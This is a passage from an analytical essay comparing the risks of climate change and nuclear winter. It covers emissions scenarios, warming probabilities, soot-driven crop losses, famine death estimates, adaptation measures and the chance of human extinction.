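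The highest emissions in the new set of scenarios are much lower than in earlier sets. In SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario in the previous set, the world burns far more coal and emits about 7,600 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100. In the new high scenario, governments roll back climate policies and the world emits 3,820 billion tonnes. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call the old emission levels implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly.

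In 2023, Kemp was less willing to rule out very high emissions. He pointed out that past emissions had followed the old worst-case scenario most closely, and cited a study in which emissions had a more than 35% chance of exceeding that scenario under plausible economic growth. More recent data support the view of van Vuuren's group. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, and were almost flat in 2025.

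Kemp's doubts about forecasting a century of economic and political change still apply. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that emissions could fall outside their range. Their scenarios also assume that climate damage does not affect the economy. Severe damage could lower emissions by shrinking economies, or keep them high by weakening governments' ability to cut them.

### The chances of 4 °C and 6 °C

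Hausfather calculated the chance of passing 4 °C for his medium scenario, in which governments keep the policies of 2025, and some of the odds for his high scenario. He gave no figures for 6 °C, but a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve with a longer upper tail, fits his results well enough for rough estimates. The figures marked with an asterisk come from this curve.

| | Medium scenario | High scenario |
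|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Chance of more than 4 °C by 2100 | 3% | About 14%* |
| Chance of more than 4 °C by 2150 | 25% | 60% |
| Chance of more than 5 °C by 2150 | About 4%* | 20% |
| Chance of more than 6 °C by 2100 | Below 1 in 10,000* | Below 1 in 1,000* |
| Chance of more than 6 °C by 2150 | Below 1%* | About 4%* |

The high scenario is only 0.4 °C warmer than the medium scenario in 2100, but its chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 is over four times higher. In the medium scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C is eight times higher by 2150 than by 2100, and it reaches about 50% if emissions continue after 2150.

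These odds apply only if the world follows the given scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, because that requires subjective judgements on which researchers disagree. If the high scenario had a 20% chance, the medium one 50%, and the lower ones the remaining 30%, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 would be about 4%, with almost none of it coming from the lower scenarios.

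Under SSP5-8.5, the same kind of curve gives about a 7% chance of 6 °C of warming by 2100, so ruling out that scenario removes most of the risk of warming that extreme this century.

The figures for 6 °C are much less reliable than those for 4 °C, because the model was not built to include every possible feedback. A 1 in 1,000 chance that it misses something large enough to take warming past 6 °C by 2100 would alone be at least ten times the figure for the medium scenario. Kemp also found that research neglects high temperatures. More than 60% of the IPCC authors surveyed by *Nature* expected at least 3 °C by 2100, but fewer than 10% of the temperature mentions in IPCC reports are of warming that high.

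### Carbon-cycle feedbacks and tipping points

Oceans, plants and soils absorb roughly half of the CO2 that people emit, but they absorb less as the world warms. In the simulations by Rockström and colleagues, the same emissions led to about 35 ppm more CO2 in 2300 in the more sensitive climate. At a concentration of around 560 ppm and a sensitivity of 4 °C, the extra CO2 adds about a third of a degree of warming.

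Projections from earlier rounds of climate models mostly omitted this effect because modellers gave every model the same CO2 concentrations. In the new round, most models will calculate the concentration from emissions, so the range of projected warming will include uncertainty about the carbon cycle.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself. The assessment that Kemp cites covers 16 such parts. It concludes that six of them, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and tropical coral reefs, would probably tip at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. According to Climate Action Tracker, 1.5 °C of warming combined with deforestation could turn much of the Amazon rainforest into savannah.

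Most of these changes would do great harm without adding much to global temperature. Losing the ice sheets would mainly raise sea levels, over centuries or longer. Some researchers fear that one change could set off others and commit the world to much higher temperatures, but Kemp calls the findings on such cascades nascent.

### Low clouds, methane and a runaway greenhouse

The best-known mechanism for extreme warming is the loss of stratocumulus clouds, the low, flat decks that cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight. These clouds persist because their tops lose heat to space, which stirs the air below and draws up moisture from the sea. High levels of greenhouse gases reduce this heat loss. Tapio Schneider and colleagues (2019) simulated such clouds in detail over a small patch of ocean and found that they broke up at about 1,300 ppm of CO2, adding about 8 °C to global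 temperature. If each doubling of CO2 otherwise causes 3 °C of warming, the total would be almost 15 °C. The clouds formed again only after CO2 had fallen well below the level at which they broke up.

The mechanism is physically plausible, but the threshold and size of the effect come from one simplified model. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that Schneider's team acknowledged large uncertainties.

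A CO2 concentration of 1,300 ppm is also a long way off. One ppm of CO2 weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so raising the concentration from today's 425 ppm to that level would take about 6,800 billion tonnes, even if the oceans and land absorbed none of it. Emissions in the new high scenario total a little over half that by 2100. If half of all emissions stayed in the air and the world kept emitting 55 billion tonnes a year after 2100, CO2 would reach 1,300 ppm in about 2280. Weaker absorption or other greenhouse gases would make this happen sooner. Kemp wrote that concentrations could approach this level by 2100, which made more sense when SSP5-8.5 was the standard worst case.

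Methane from permafrost is a more likely feedback but probably a weaker one. As frozen soil thaws, microbes break down its plant remains and release CO2 and methane. Methane traps much more heat than CO2, but it lasts only about a decade in the air, so a slow release builds up far less. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum 2024) cites a review that found permafrost thaw unlikely to cause rapid warming. The thaw could still add to total warming over centuries and make emission targets harder to meet.

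A runaway greenhouse would be far worse. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. In a runaway, the Earth can no longer shed extra heat as it warms, so the temperature keeps rising until the oceans boil away. In a moist greenhouse, the oceans remain, but water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and slowly escapes to space. A runaway would require the feedback parameter described earlier to fall to zero, and even a climate sensitivity of 5 °C leaves it at about 0.8 watts per square metre per degree.

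*Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) claims in its subtitle that a runaway is "still possible". It compares the Earth to water heated in a thermos and fits exponential curves to the CO2 and temperature record. That record covers less than 2 °C of warming, so it is poor evidence about a planet tens of degrees hotter.

Past climates are better evidence. The Earth was at least 6 °C warmer 50 million years ago, when CO2 was probably above 1,000 ppm and the sun was less than 1% dimmer than now, and no runaway warming occurred. Baum notes that the brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, but only in hundreds of millions to billions of years.

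### What past hot climates show

Past hot periods show how the whole climate system responds, including feedbacks that modellers may have missed. They suggest that warming over thousands of years could exceed what the formula predicts. Rovang plots the two Rockström runs against reconstructions of CO2 and temperature over the last 66 million years. Even with a sensitivity of 4 °C, the simulated world in the year 3000 is much cooler than the Earth usually was at similar CO2 levels. One reason is that ice sheets and vegetation take thousands of years to adjust fully, and they amplify the warming as they do. Other gases and factors also affected past temperatures, so the comparison does not measure sensitivity directly.

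The same period gives some reason to take the loss of low clouds seriously. Schneider's team suggested that this loss might help explain some of the very hot climates of the past.

The fossil record shows that complex life can flourish in a much hotter world, which is evidence against the idea that 6 °C of warming would in itself make the planet unliveable. But humans have never lived in a world that hot, and warming probably played a central part in most of the great mass extinctions, along with other stresses such as loss of oxygen in the oceans.

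The speed of present warming is the main limit on the analogy with past climates. Kemp estimates that 6 °C of warming within about a century would be ten times faster than the warming during the end-Permian extinction, the worst on record. When warming takes thousands of years, forests can spread towards the poles, and ocean sediments can neutralise some of the acid that forms as seawater absorbs CO2. Both processes are too slow to keep pace with warming over a few decades.

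A hot climate that developed slowly is therefore better evidence of the final temperature than of the damage during the warming. Comparing the speeds of warming is also uncertain, because a layer of ancient rock often averages over thousands of years and can hide a short burst of rapid warming.

### How this uncertainty differs from nuclear winter

Some warming is certain, and the danger lies in the upper end of a continuous range of possible warming. Nuclear winter would follow only from a nuclear war, a rare event that may never happen. Scientists can check parts of a climate risk estimate against measurements every year, but they can't check the chance of war this way.

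Warming would also last longer than a nuclear winter. Soot would mostly clear from the stratosphere within a decade or two. In the Rockström run with a climate sensitivity of 3 °C and an intermediate emissions path, the world in the year 3000 is still 2.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

Baum argues that great uncertainty about climate change is a reason to take it more seriously as a possible global catastrophe. Suppose two scientists both expect 3 °C of warming, with bell-shaped distributions, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the other 1 °C. The chance of exceeding 5 °C is about 1 in 30,000 for the first and 1 in 44 for the second. The argument fails if the extra uncertainty is only about how mild the warming could be. Baum also thinks that much of the uncertainty about climate catastrophe comes from how societies would react to moderate warming. Temperature forecasts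 don't cover those reactions or the number of deaths at each temperature.

Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, as in Kemp's imagined extinction, could make climate risk more like nuclear risk, because decades' worth of warming could arrive within years if a war or another disaster stopped the spraying. Kemp thinks spraying might make the typical outcome milder than under unchecked climate change but the worst case more severe.

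## How many people would die: studies of food and heat

After a large nuclear war, most deaths would come from hunger, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. Warming kills through heat, poorer harvests and disease. To estimate either death toll, researchers start with a simulated climate, estimate its effects on crops and human health, and make assumptions about how people would respond. For nuclear winter, these assumptions can change the estimate by billions of deaths.

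### Harvests under the soot

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues, who included Robock and Toon, published the best-known estimate in 2022. They simulated six wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. Five are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, with attacks on cities in seven countries, including China and Japan.

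They fed the simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and grass, and modelled the catch of sea fish from ocean temperature and plankton growth. They assumed that harvests of every other crop would fall by the average for the four food crops, and that production of meat, milk and farmed fish would fall in line with animal feed.

With 5 Tg of soot, cropland cools by up to 1.5 °C and the four crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, which would be a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. The loss reaches about 50% with 47 Tg and about 90% with 150 Tg, which cools cropland by up to 14.8 °C. Sea fish decline less than crops, but wild catches supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

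Countries far from a nuclear war could lose more food than the countries fighting it. Two years after an India–Pakistan war that produced 47 Tg of soot, the food supply would be down 79% in the United States and 89% in Russia, but only 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan. The northern countries would lose more because their farms are already close to the cold limit for their crops. These figures leave out bomb damage to farms, roads and ports, which would hit India and Pakistan hardest.

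Other crop models broadly support these results. Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) ran six of them for the 5 Tg war and found a loss of about 12% in the worst year, so Xia's single model may somewhat underestimate the damage. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), Yuning Shi and colleagues simulated maize with a different model and found losses of 7% with 5 Tg and 80% with 150 Tg. Recovery took 7 to 12 years.

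### From calories to deaths

Xia's group made four main assumptions to turn lost calories into deaths:

- People eat all stored food in the first year, so only new production counts in the second.
- All international trade in food stops.
- Half of the crops that livestock now eat go to people, and the rest still feed animals.
- Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and everyone else gets nothing.

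The people left with nothing are the estimated famine deaths.

| Soot | Weapons used | Killed by the explosions | Without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
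| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010. The researchers did not subtract the people killed by the bombs before dividing up the food, so adding the two death columns would count some people twice.

Xia's group concluded that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. To reach the first figure, India and Pakistan would have to use at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that counts nuclear weapons, put their combined stock at about 350 in 2025. If each side used half of its weapons, as the National Academies committee thought likely, and they were about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, the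 war would fall between the first two rows. The famine would kill hundreds of millions of people.

### How much of the famine comes from the end of trade

Xia's group also estimated that if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, domestic production could support only 94.8% of people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war (5 Tg), where people eat half of the animals' grain. The estimated famine in that war therefore comes mainly from the end of trade.

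Food distribution also matters in the larger India–Pakistan wars. If the world shared its food equally, the harvest after 5 Tg of soot would feed everyone at normal levels of activity with no change in diet. Even with 47 Tg, everyone could be fed if people also ate all the crops now fed to livestock and wasted nothing at home. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths therefore depends on countries keeping their food and farmers continuing to feed animals. At 150 Tg, the world's food supply falls by about 77%, and no way of sharing it could save most people.

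Equal sharing is very unlikely. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024), point out that countries banned food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, in crises far milder than a nuclear winter. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), modelled trade in four staple crops after a war that produces 37 Tg of soot. They found that most countries would lose 50–100% of their imports, mainly because the big exporters are in the regions that would cool most and would have little left to sell. To share the remaining food, countries such as India would have to send grain to places that now export it.

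Jägermeyr and colleagues found that reserves and trade could absorb most of the loss in food production in the first year after a nuclear war that put 5 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. But by the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat would be down by more than 20% in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion.

### How far people could adapt

Rivers and colleagues used Xia's harvest estimates for the 150 Tg war to estimate how many people the world could feed if it adapted. They added adaptation measures one at a time and calculated the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, assuming the rest got nothing. I calculated the last column for a world of 8 billion people.

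| Measures added in turn | Fed without food trade | Fed with food trade | Left without food if trade stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – | 6.8 billion |
| Animal feed and biofuel crops go to people, less waste | 29% | 52% | 5.7 billion |
| Rationing, so that stores last into the coldest years | 37% | – | 5.0 billion |
| People eat before animals do | 51% | 69% | 3.9 billion |
| New "resilient" foods | 68% | 109% | 2.6 billion |

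Resilient foods are those that need little sunlight or warmth. Rivers and colleagues include cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. If all of these were used and trade continued, production would slightly exceed what everyone needs.

They call this a best case. It would require about 300 times the world's 2016 output of synthetic rope for seaweed farms, and greenhouses covering 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. The model also leaves out the war's damage to power grids, ports and banks, and any shortage of fertiliser or seed. Most of the team work for ALLFED, an organisation that promotes these foods, which is a reason to check the figures for new foods carefully. But more conventional steps, such as rationing and eating animal feed, raise the share of people fed from 15%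 to 51% even without trade or new foods.

Xia's assumption that stores run out within a year fits some countries much better than others. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long the United States could live on its stores if every crop died at once. With rationing and no grain for animals, the food would last 21 to 22 months from September, when stocks are lowest, and almost 70 months from December. He thinks the country could probably build enough factories in that time to feed itself on bacteria grown on natural gas. The factories would cost $530 billion and use about 16% of the country's yearly gas output. He assumes that industry is undamaged, which would not be true of the United States after a war with Russia. Worldwide, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, expect stocks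 to last only three to six months.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether people could stay healthy on resilient foods. Their sample diets met most nutritional needs but fell short on some vitamins, including D, E and K. They judged that none of these shortages would have to be life-threatening if governments had prepared.

Preparation could matter even in a country that escapes the worst cold, such as New Zealand. It exports 3.9 times as much food energy as its people eat, but much of that is milk powder, which depends on large factories, fertiliser and imported diesel. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023) finds that, among frost-resistant crops, wheat and carrots would need the least land to supply the whole population with energy and protein. Current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short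 of the country's needs even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short after a 150 Tg war. After such a war, farmers would have to plant more than three times as much, or keep some livestock on grass.

Choosing better seed would help less than changing who eats the harvest. Shi's group found that maize varieties that ripen faster in the cold would raise production by 10% compared with no adaptation. If the harvest had fallen to 20% of normal, these varieties would bring it to 22%. Farmers might struggle to get the seed, so the team proposed that countries store kits of suitable seed for each region.

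### Ultraviolet light

The loss of ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* estimates that a 5 Tg war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin-cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years and 21,000 to 75,000 over a century. Even the highest figure is about 0.03% of the famine deaths that Xia's group estimated for a war of that size.

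After a 150 Tg war, there would be about 16,000 fewer skin-cancer deaths over the century, because the soot would at first block about 90% of the most harmful ultraviolet rays. By the eighth or ninth year, those rays would be about 40% stronger than normal, because much of the soot would be gone while the ozone was still thin. The calculation assumes that people spend as much time outdoors as before. It uses the population of the year 2000 and leaves out famine deaths.

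Damage to crops is a bigger concern. Shi's group estimated that ultraviolet light could cut maize production by a further 7%. *Simulating the unthinkable*, a Penn State news release by Mulhollem, adds this to the 80% loss from cold and darkness to get a worst case of 87%. The sum probably overstates the loss in any single year, because the ultraviolet damage peaks six to eight years after the war, when the harvest would already be recovering.

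### A typical war and a worst case

The 150 Tg scenario assumes that 4,400 weapons burn cities. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the risk in 2019, thought the United States and Russia would mostly aim at each other's missile silos and bases, not at cities. She estimated that such a war would produce about 31 Tg of soot, with a 90% range of 14 to 68 Tg and an 11% chance of more than 50 Tg.

Her estimate of famine deaths was nevertheless 5.5 billion, with a range of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. She had little evidence linking soot to deaths, so she drew a curve through a few earlier guesses and called the result extremely speculative. Xia's later results give a lower toll for the same amount of soot. Interpolating between the 27 Tg and 37 Tg rows of the table gives about 1.7 billion deaths from starvation at 31 Tg, less than a third of the number for 150 Tg.

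Rodriguez assumed that the Robock group's research was correct, and warned that accounting for doubts about it could substantially lower the expected harm. If Los Alamos is right about how cities burn, far less soot would reach the stratosphere, and most deaths would come from the explosions and the breakdown of trade.

### Deaths from heat

The 2025 report of the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Cold currently kills more, so warming also saves lives, and a useful estimate of deaths from warming has to count both effects.

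Carleton and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, used death records from 40 countries to estimate how daily temperature affects death rates. Very cold and very hot days both raise death rates, especially among old people, but the effect is weaker in richer places and in places used to the heat. Under high emissions that scenario builders now call implausible, they projected 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100, or 221 without adaptation or rising incomes. In a world of 10 billion people, the lower rate would mean about 7 million extra deaths a year.

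*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) adds temperature-related deaths to an economic model of climate change. It estimates a total of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1 °C, but 9 million if it warms by 2.4 °C, so about 40% less warming leads to almost 90% fewer deaths. Projected warming under present policies is 2.6 to 2.9 °C, and a straight line between the two results gives about 25 million deaths at 2.8 °C.

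Even in a fairly cool region like Europe, the lives saved from cold may not make up for those lost to heat. Masselot and colleagues (2025) projected 2.3 million extra deaths in 854 European cities by 2099 under fairly high emissions if people did not adapt further, even after subtracting the lives saved from cold.

### Crop loss and disease in a warmer world

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) uses records of six staple crops from 12,658 regions to measure how farmers have coped with heat. The records cover two-thirds of the world's crop calories. Each degree of warming cuts production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended intake. Adaptation and higher incomes offset about a third of the losses by the end of the century. Some of the largest losses fall on today's main grain regions, where farmers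 have had little reason to prepare for heat.

At 3 °C, the loss would be about 360 kilocalories per person per day. The 5 Tg war would cut the food supply by about 230 if farmers kept feeding animals as usual. The two losses are of similar size, though the measures differ because Hultgren's warming figure includes crops that animals eat. Their consequences would probably be very different, because the war would remove the food within a year or two, while warming would remove it over decades in which better seed and more fertiliser could raise harvests. The 360 kilocalories are a loss compared with a world without warming, and people could still have more to eat than they do today.

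Springmann and colleagues (2016) estimated 529,000 extra adult deaths in 2050 under high emissions, mostly because people would eat less fruit and fewer vegetables. The World Health Organization (2014) projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from four causes: 95,000 from undernutrition in children, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among old people. It assumed continued economic growth and better health care.

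These studies add up separate, gradual effects. They do not cover wars over food or water, or several harvests failing in the same year, which *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) describes as already more likely because of climate change. Pearce and Parncutt (2023) tried to include such indirect harm and estimated roughly a billion deaths over about a century if warming reaches 2 °C. Their figure comes from a rule of thumb, one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned, and is best read as an order-of-magnitude guess.

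### A sudden shock and a slow toll

The other estimates for warming give a rough central total of 80 million deaths over the 75 years to 2100. Heat causes about 25 million. Child undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoea add about 15 million if the WHO's yearly rate holds throughout, and poorer adult diets add about 40 million if Springmann's figure for 2050 applies every year. The diet estimate is probably too high, because Springmann assumed high emissions.

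| | Typical case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia nuclear war, if it happens | 1.7 billion (31 Tg) | 5.3 billion (150 Tg) |
| Warming to 2100 | 80 million (about 2.8 °C) | 83 million from heat alone (4.1 °C) |
| Period over which people die | About two years | 75 years or more |

Eighty million deaths over 75 years is about 1 million a year, less than 2% of the world's deaths in a normal year. The typical war would cause as many deaths in about two years as the world normally has in about 28. Governments, hospitals and farms could keep working through an extra 1 million deaths a year, but they might not survive the war's toll.

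The war's toll also has to be multiplied by the probability that the war happens. A war that would starve 1.7 billion people has the same expected toll as 80 million deaths from warming if the chance of war over the same 75 years is about 1 in 20. For someone who thinks the Los Alamos view has a 50% chance of being right, and expects almost no famine if it is, the tolls are equal if the chance of war is about 1 in 10.

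### Comparing like with like

Some critics of nuclear winter research object that many comparisons set an extreme nuclear winter beside a middle estimate of warming. They use the 99th percentile for nuclear winter, which only 1 outcome in 100 exceeds, and the median for warming. Nuclear winter then looks worse partly because of that choice.

The objection holds for the 150 Tg war. Even if the US and Russia go to war, a lognormal curve fitted to Rodriguez's range puts the chance of a 150 Tg war at about 1 in 2,000. In Hausfather's medium scenario, equally unlikely warming would be about 5.2 °C in 2100, not 2.9 °C, and none of the death totals above covers a world that hot. Comparing 5.3 billion deaths from the war with 80 million from warming makes the war look about 66 times as deadly, but the ratio is about 21 for a typical war and typical warming.

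The studies also differ in how much adaptation they assume. Xia's group assumed people would do little to adapt except eat some of the grain now fed to animals, while Carleton's group assumed societies would become richer and better prepared. Without those changes, their projected death rate triples. Rivers and colleagues estimate that all adaptations except trade would together reduce the number of people left unfed after a nuclear war from 6.8 billion to 2.6 billion. Comparing a nuclear war estimate that leaves out adaptation with a warming estimate that includes it therefore exaggerates the gap by a factor of two or three.

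Critics also suspect that Robock's group has combined too many pessimistic assumptions. The soot estimate is a product of five numbers, so errors in them multiply. If the numbers are independent, equally uncertain and each set at its 90th percentile, the product is at about the 99.8th percentile. Using a distribution for each number, as Rodriguez did for several of hers, avoids this problem but cannot correct bias in the underlying studies.

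Some of the assumptions about food instead make the estimated death toll too low. Xia's group left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, ultraviolet damage and the loss of pollinators, and assumed that irrigation water would never run short. Most studies of deaths from warming similarly leave out war, migration and the failure of states. Their totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for warming of 4 °C or more, when these are most likely.

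## Whether such a catastrophe could end in extinction

Even in the worst war that Xia's group modelled, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. For humanity to die out, later disasters would have to kill 99.9996% of these survivors, leaving only a few thousand. A death toll in the billions therefore does not show that extinction would follow. Researchers who estimate the chance of extinction after such a famine base their estimates on past eruptions, geography, food stores and the record of past societies.

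### Oman's estimate for a nuclear winter

In 2012 Luke Oman estimated that a nuclear winter caused by 150 Tg of soot would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. That is the chance if a war produces that much soot, so the chance of extinction from such a winter this century is lower.

Oman compared the war in his simulation to the Toba eruption, which people survived. He thought the eruption could have changed the climate about as much and for about as long. He also agreed that many eruptions of that size must have happened over tens of millions of years without wiping out our ancestors.

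Toba is near the equator and presumably cooled both hemispheres, whereas a nuclear war among northern countries would leave most of its soot in the north. Oman put the chance of effects materially worse than Toba's at 20–30% in the Northern Hemisphere but only 1–5% in the Southern. Humanity would avoid extinction if people survived in either hemisphere, so he treated the southern one as the limiting case. He expected survivors there to live mainly by fishing and low-yield farming without fuel or fertiliser.

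If all the extinction risk comes from that 1–5%, his figures imply that even a southern winter worse than Toba would have only a 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. He gave no separate argument for odds that low.

Oman said that he had never made such an estimate before and could be wrong. His largest doubt was about the Toba eruption, which newer papers suggested had cooled the climate less than he had assumed. If a weaker shock had still nearly wiped out humanity, a nuclear winter would be significantly more likely to cause extinction.

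Later evidence points to weak cooling, under 1 °C at Lake Chala, and makes a worldwide population crash unlikely. There is therefore less reason to fear that humanity nearly died out, but its survival is also much less reassuring. That people survived a degree of cooling for a year or two is little evidence that they could survive a world 8 °C colder for much of a decade.

The longer record cannot support Oman's figure either. If our ancestors survived *n* eruptions, the rule Baum uses for events that have never happened puts the chance of extinction per eruption at about 1 in 3*n*. For the chance to be as low as 1 in 10,000, they would have had to survive more than 3,000 eruptions the size of Toba. Even at one every 60,000 years, the shortest interval in the current estimates, that would take 200 million years. Oman's figure therefore depends on his judgement that some people in the south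 could feed themselves.

Estimates this low are also sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning behind them. If there is a 1% chance that Oman's whole approach is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 20, that possibility alone adds 1 in 2,000 to the risk, five times his upper figure. He asked two colleagues, who replied "very close to 0" and "very low probability", and he knew of nobody who would give a higher estimate. But he had never seen anyone else estimate the risk numerically.

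### Refuges, food stores and the smallest viable population

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that New Zealand and south-east Australia are unlikely targets and that the sea would protect them from the worst cold. He found it hard to see why they would not survive a nuclear winter with most of their technology and institutions intact. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand in nuclear winter* argues that it is fairly easy to see why they would not. Trade would stop, starving countries might attack, perhaps more than a billion people might try to get in, and nobody can predict how New Zealanders would react to the deaths of billions elsewhere. Baum adds that much of the technology Ord expects to survive depends on global supply chains.

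These are good reasons to expect New Zealand to become poorer and perhaps unrecognisable, but weaker reasons to expect that no one would be left, since its population of roughly 5 million would have to fall by 99.9% to reach 5,000.

Rodriguez gives the fullest treatment of small surviving populations in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She considered three disasters, which kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The last leaves 800,000 survivors with wrecked infrastructure and a temporarily changed climate, and she still thought extinction within a generation fairly unlikely. She put the point at which extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

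One estimate puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at 100 to 1,000, lower than Oman's 1,000 to 5,000. A group that falls below the minimum has a higher risk of inherited disease but can still survive. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, for example, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Rodriguez relies heavily on the survivors being scattered. Suppose a disaster leaves 8 million people, and each separate group of them has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out depends on how many groups there are:

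| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

She does not find the last two rows plausible, because a group of 100,000 or a million people would be very unlikely to have a 99% chance of dying out.

The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the risk if they are not. A drought or a local war would affect only some groups, but a second worldwide disaster, such as a global winter or a new disease, could reach them all. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that no group can survive, the risk of extinction is at least 1 in 1,000 however many groups there are.

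Survivors would also need skills that most city dwellers lack. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more well-equipped men died in the Arctic while the local Inuit lived there by hunting. But she says that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and that tens of millions of them would probably still have the knowledge, land and tools to feed themselves. That estimate assumes the disaster would not change the climate, whereas after a 150 Tg war many of these farmers would have no growing season.

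Food stores could carry people through that gap. Ten years of food for 5,000 people comes to about 11,000 tonnes of grain, a fraction of what one large cargo ship carries. Worldwide, stores would last everyone only three to six months, but if 99% of people died at once, the same stores would last the remaining 80 million for 25 to 50 years if none of it spoiled. In a famine, hungry people would eat the stores before they died. Stored grain would therefore help the survivors of a pandemic far more than the survivors of a nuclear winter, unless someone had guarded a stock from the start.

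### Larger arsenals

All these arguments are about a war fought with roughly today's weapons. Ord (2024) explained in *The Precipice Revisited* that he had not rated the risk from nuclear war higher partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction. But he now expects arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire in 2026, and its terms did not allow another renewal.

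There were more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and about 14,000 around 2020. A new arms race could produce many more weapons than the last one because economies have grown. In the 1950s the United States spent about a tenth of its output on its military. If it spent the same share of a $21 trillion economy, and put half of that into missiles costing $50 million to $100 million each, it could build 10,000 to 20,000 missiles a year, each with several warheads.

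Oman thought that even a hundredfold increase in the arsenal would matter less than its size suggests, because the number of cities that could burn is limited. He saw a greater danger in more of the soot ending up in the Southern Hemisphere. A larger arsenal would also be easier to spread over southern targets, which would remove the refuge that his estimate and Ord's both depend on.

Governments could also build warheads that produce longer-lasting fallout, or use engineered diseases in the same war. Nobody can estimate how likely such arsenals are, but the possibility of them is the main reason not to assume that a low extinction risk from today's weapons will hold for the whole century.

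### Whether warming could kill everyone directly

Survivors could not wait out warming as they might a nuclear winter, so the case against direct extinction depends on how hot the planet can get. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) built several models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

He thinks the most plausible route to extinction would be a runaway greenhouse effect, which requires at least 3,000 ppm of CO2 in climate models. Estimates of recoverable fossil fuel range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. If people burned all 3 trillion tonnes and all the CO2 stayed in the air, the concentration would reach about 1,800 ppm.

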